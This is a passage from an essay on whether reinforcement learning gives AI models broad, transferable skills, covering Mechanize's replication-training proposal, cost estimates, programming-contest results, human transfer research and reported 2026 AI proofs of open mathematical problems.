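Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, agree with the sceptics that reinforcement learning currently produces brittle abilities that generalise poorly. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), they blame this on training in only a few narrow environments. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, often better than the specialised models. Barnett and colleagues expect the same to happen in reinforcement learning once models train on thousands of diverse environments.

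They measure practice by how long people would take to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of non-stop work. Its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Using a thousand times as much computation, which would match the pre-training of leading models in 2025, implies roughly 6,000 years of tasks. They round this up to 10,000 years and compare it to the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game Grand Theft Auto V.

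Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 11 million eight-hour tasks. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, they would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. Barnett and colleagues propose a cheaper source of tasks, which they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program, such as an encryption tool, and must write one that behaves identically. The original program serves as the verifier. There is plenty of software to replicate, and long replication tasks reward a model for following instructions exactly, noticing its earlier mistakes and recovering from them.

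The comparison with GPT-3 is weakest on variety. Internet text covers almost everything people write about, whereas replication tasks are all software. The experiments with small models suggest that a learned rule extends along the dimensions that varied in training, so training on millions of programs might produce a model that is superb at programming but no better at negotiating contracts. Barnett and colleagues partly concede this. They doubt that replication training will automate all labour or make models good at management and planning outside software, and they describe it as a bridge to some later method. They also sell environments, so they profit if developers accept their argument.

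It is also unclear whether a thousandfold increase is enough. Patel cites an estimate by Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase in computing to give about the same boost as one new generation of GPT. Patel adds that reinforcement learning has no public trend like the very regular one for pre-training. However, the three researchers Patel interviewed in September were trying to explain why reinforcement learning had worked better than most of the industry expected a year earlier. The best public test of breadth, with up to 400 environments, found a real but small gain on outside benchmarks. Nobody has published a comparable test with thousands of environments.

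### Adding skills one at a time

Developers might transform the economy even if models never learn as well as people. They would find a valuable skill that models lack, build training problems for it, include them in the next large training run, and then move on to another skill. Some people who accept Millidge's account of progress think this process could automate most jobs within about a decade.

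The cost looks affordable. The 11 million tasks would provide 11,000 for each of 1,000 kinds of job. Buying them at the top price would cost $22 billion, and computing would add $26 billion at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task. Patel puts the yearly wages of the world's office workers in the tens of trillions of dollars, so even if the true cost were 20 times higher, it would be small beside those wages.

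It is harder to tell whether any set of 11,000 tasks covers a job. Patel thinks no fixed list can, because the work changes from day to day even for one person. A job also involves deciding which task to do next and noticing when a plan has gone wrong, and training on separate tasks may never exercise these skills. Learning new skills can also weaken old ones, as when practice in one text environment lowered success in the others, so developers have to keep training the model on the whole collection.

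How the cost grows depends on whether each new skill makes the next one easier to learn. Suppose that the first job needs 10,000 training tasks and that every later job needs 1% fewer than the one before. The total for any number of jobs then stays below

10,000 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000,000 tasks.

If learning one job doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed for the next, 1,000 jobs need 10 million tasks, and each new kind of work adds another 10,000. If the number keeps falling, the model eventually learns new jobs from almost no new tasks, as Mechanize hopes. Developers could measure this by recording how many tasks each new skill takes to reach a given pass rate, but they say little about their training data.

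Steady average progress doesn't show whether a model is becoming more able in general or learning unrelated skills one at a time. O'Neill said that a model's pass rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, but that the average over dozens of tasks looks smooth. With 50 such tasks, each jump raises the average by only about 1.8 points. Teaching a model 50 unrelated skills one after another would therefore produce much the same gradual rise as a general improvement.

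Researchers remain divided in 2026. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect, and concludes that such shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience.

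### Specialists and generalists in programming contests

Programming contests offer the nearest thing to a direct comparison between specialised and general training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems. The first, o1, was a general reasoning model. The second, o1-ioi, was o1 with more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and a hand-written strategy for choosing which answers to submit. The strategy generated thousands of programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups. The third, o3, was a later general model with much more reinforcement learning and no hand-written contest strategy.

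The table shows their ratings on Codeforces contests held after the training data for o1 ended.

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

In a rating system of this kind, the chance that one contestant finishes ahead of another rated d points lower is

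1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The extra practice added 134 points, so o1-ioi without its strategy would finish ahead of o1 about 68% of the time. The strategy added another 407 points, but o3 would finish ahead of o1-ioi with the strategy about 95% of the time.

On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, close to the middle of the field. A later version of o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal mark of about 360, with a much simpler way of choosing its submissions. During training, o3 had also learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its results with those of its faster solution.

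Broader training therefore beat a modest amount of specialised training plus human ingenuity. This does not show that o3's programming skill came from other fields, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power and fresher data, and does not say how many contest problems were included. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose alongside the contest ratings, by 8.6 points from o1-preview to o1 and by 22.8 from o1 to o3. These gains may reflect transfer from contests to ordinary software work, but OpenAI may also have trained o3 on software repair, and the benchmark later turned out to be contaminated.

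OpenAI's results in the contests of 2025 are ambiguous in the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, the company came sixth against 330 human contestants at that year's IOI with general-purpose models, the best of which had also reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Mostafa Rohaninejad, as saying that the company trained no model specifically for the university programming finals, where its models solved all 12 problems. A model that excels at both mathematics and programming is clearly broader than a contest specialist. But a developer can avoid training a model for a particular contest and still train it on every old contest problem.

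Specialised training came back strongly in 2026. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, collected 22,000 problems and had a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write solutions with full reasoning. They fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's open models on these solutions and also trained the smaller one with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of available points scored with a single attempt at each IOI 2025 problem.

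| Model | Before contest training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion parameters) | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| GLM 5.2, a general model | 66.0% | |

Training on contest problems more than doubled the score of the weaker model, Nano, and slightly improved that of the stronger one, Ultra. Ultra still finished ahead, although it was trained on 478,000 solutions for one pass and Nano on 1.2 million for three. Both still scored below GLM 5.2. Fine-tuning alone took Nano to 46.7%, so reinforcement learning added less than two points of its 27-point gain. Millidge similarly said that synthetic reasoning data brings a large model about 80% of the way before reinforcement learning starts.

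A version of Ultra prepared for IOI 2026 scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, while the best human scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues had the model write up to 200 programs for a problem, submit ten that differed from one another, and use the scores to write better ones, for five rounds. On the 2025 problems, this method had raised the standard version of Ultra from 304 points to 502, so much of the win probably came from repeated attempts with feedback, which a general model could also use.

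Performance in these contests seems to depend mostly on general ability, though practice on contest problems also helps, most of all for a weak model. The three benchmarks that Ficek and colleagues report for these models test only contest programming, so their results don't show whether the specialists became better programmers in Patel's sense, with good judgement about how to improve a large project.

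### Do people transfer better?

Sutskever's comparison assumes that human learning spreads more widely. Psychologists call improvement on a distant task far transfer, and they have found little of it after narrow practice. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours and went from remembering seven digits to 79. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six. He had learned to code groups of digits as running times, which did not work for letters.

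Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reached the same conclusion when they combined many experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises. Any benefit for other abilities was small, and it shrank to almost nothing when the comparison group also did some new activity. Measuring a model's transfer without a control can overstate the benefit in the same way.

People often fail to apply a method to a new problem even when they have just read about it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also harm healthy tissue. The answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Roughly one in ten people solved this unaided. About three in ten solved it after reading a story in which a general splits an army among several roads to attack a fortress, and about three-quarters solved it when they were also given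 a hint that the story was relevant.

Narrow practice therefore tends to produce narrow skills in people as well as in models. If the student who practised programming for 10,000 hours were a real person, he might well have gained little outside programming, and the student with "it" probably had it before the 100 hours of practice. Broad education transfers better. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised intelligence test scores by about one to five points. This is mild evidence that breadth brings transfer, though some of the gain may come from practice at school-like tests.

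These findings don't refute Sutskever's stronger claim that people need little practice to learn something new. The student who memorised digits would have learned a new card game in minutes. Comparing people and models on that measure has the same problem as Chollet's formula, because nobody knows how to count what either learner knew beforehand.

### Proofs of open problems

In 2026 models repeatedly proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which they could not have done if they only recalled what they had read. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that an OpenAI model resolved a Paul Erdős conjecture in May about points that lie exactly one unit apart. The company then solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Between May and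 September, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, and several mathematicians checked the result (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*).

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. A few weeks earlier, Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

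These results are stronger evidence against memorisation than any fresh benchmark. The models had no published solution to recall, and Lean checks every step, so a flawed argument can't pass by luck. The models still relied on earlier research and human help. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, drawing on decades of earlier research, had raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that lie where Riemann predicted from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

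On the five-level scale, the proofs show success at new tasks across a whole field, far beyond problems that resemble the training set. They are much weaker evidence about other fields. Mathematics suits the methods of Mechanize and AlphaProof unusually well, because a computer can check every attempt and developers can generate endless problems. Williams raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle with tasks far from abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, like planning a wedding.

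There are hints that AI skill is uneven even within mathematics. Claude also helped Alpöge settle an old question about the six-dimensional sphere in August, but the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the resulting paper was "so poorly written". For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge released code and no conventional paper, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Karpathy would predict this pattern, because a verifier can reward a correct proof but not a clear explanation. The evidence is weak, however, because a researcher hurrying to announce a result has little reason to polish the text.

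The proofs do weaken one of Patel's arguments. He thought it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. Claude helped to solve one that had been open for 167 years. However, a proof has a definite goal and test. O'Neill separates research with a measurable target, which AI can automate, from research in which nobody can state the target in advance. His example of the second kind is Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train a model to predict the next piece of text, at a time when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games.

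Schulman nevertheless expects that within three or four years AI will surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer. Patel also asked all three what the most likely reason would be if AI's abilities had not exploded by 2036. Millidge answered that AI may excel on every benchmark and still face a gap between its simulated training and the real world.
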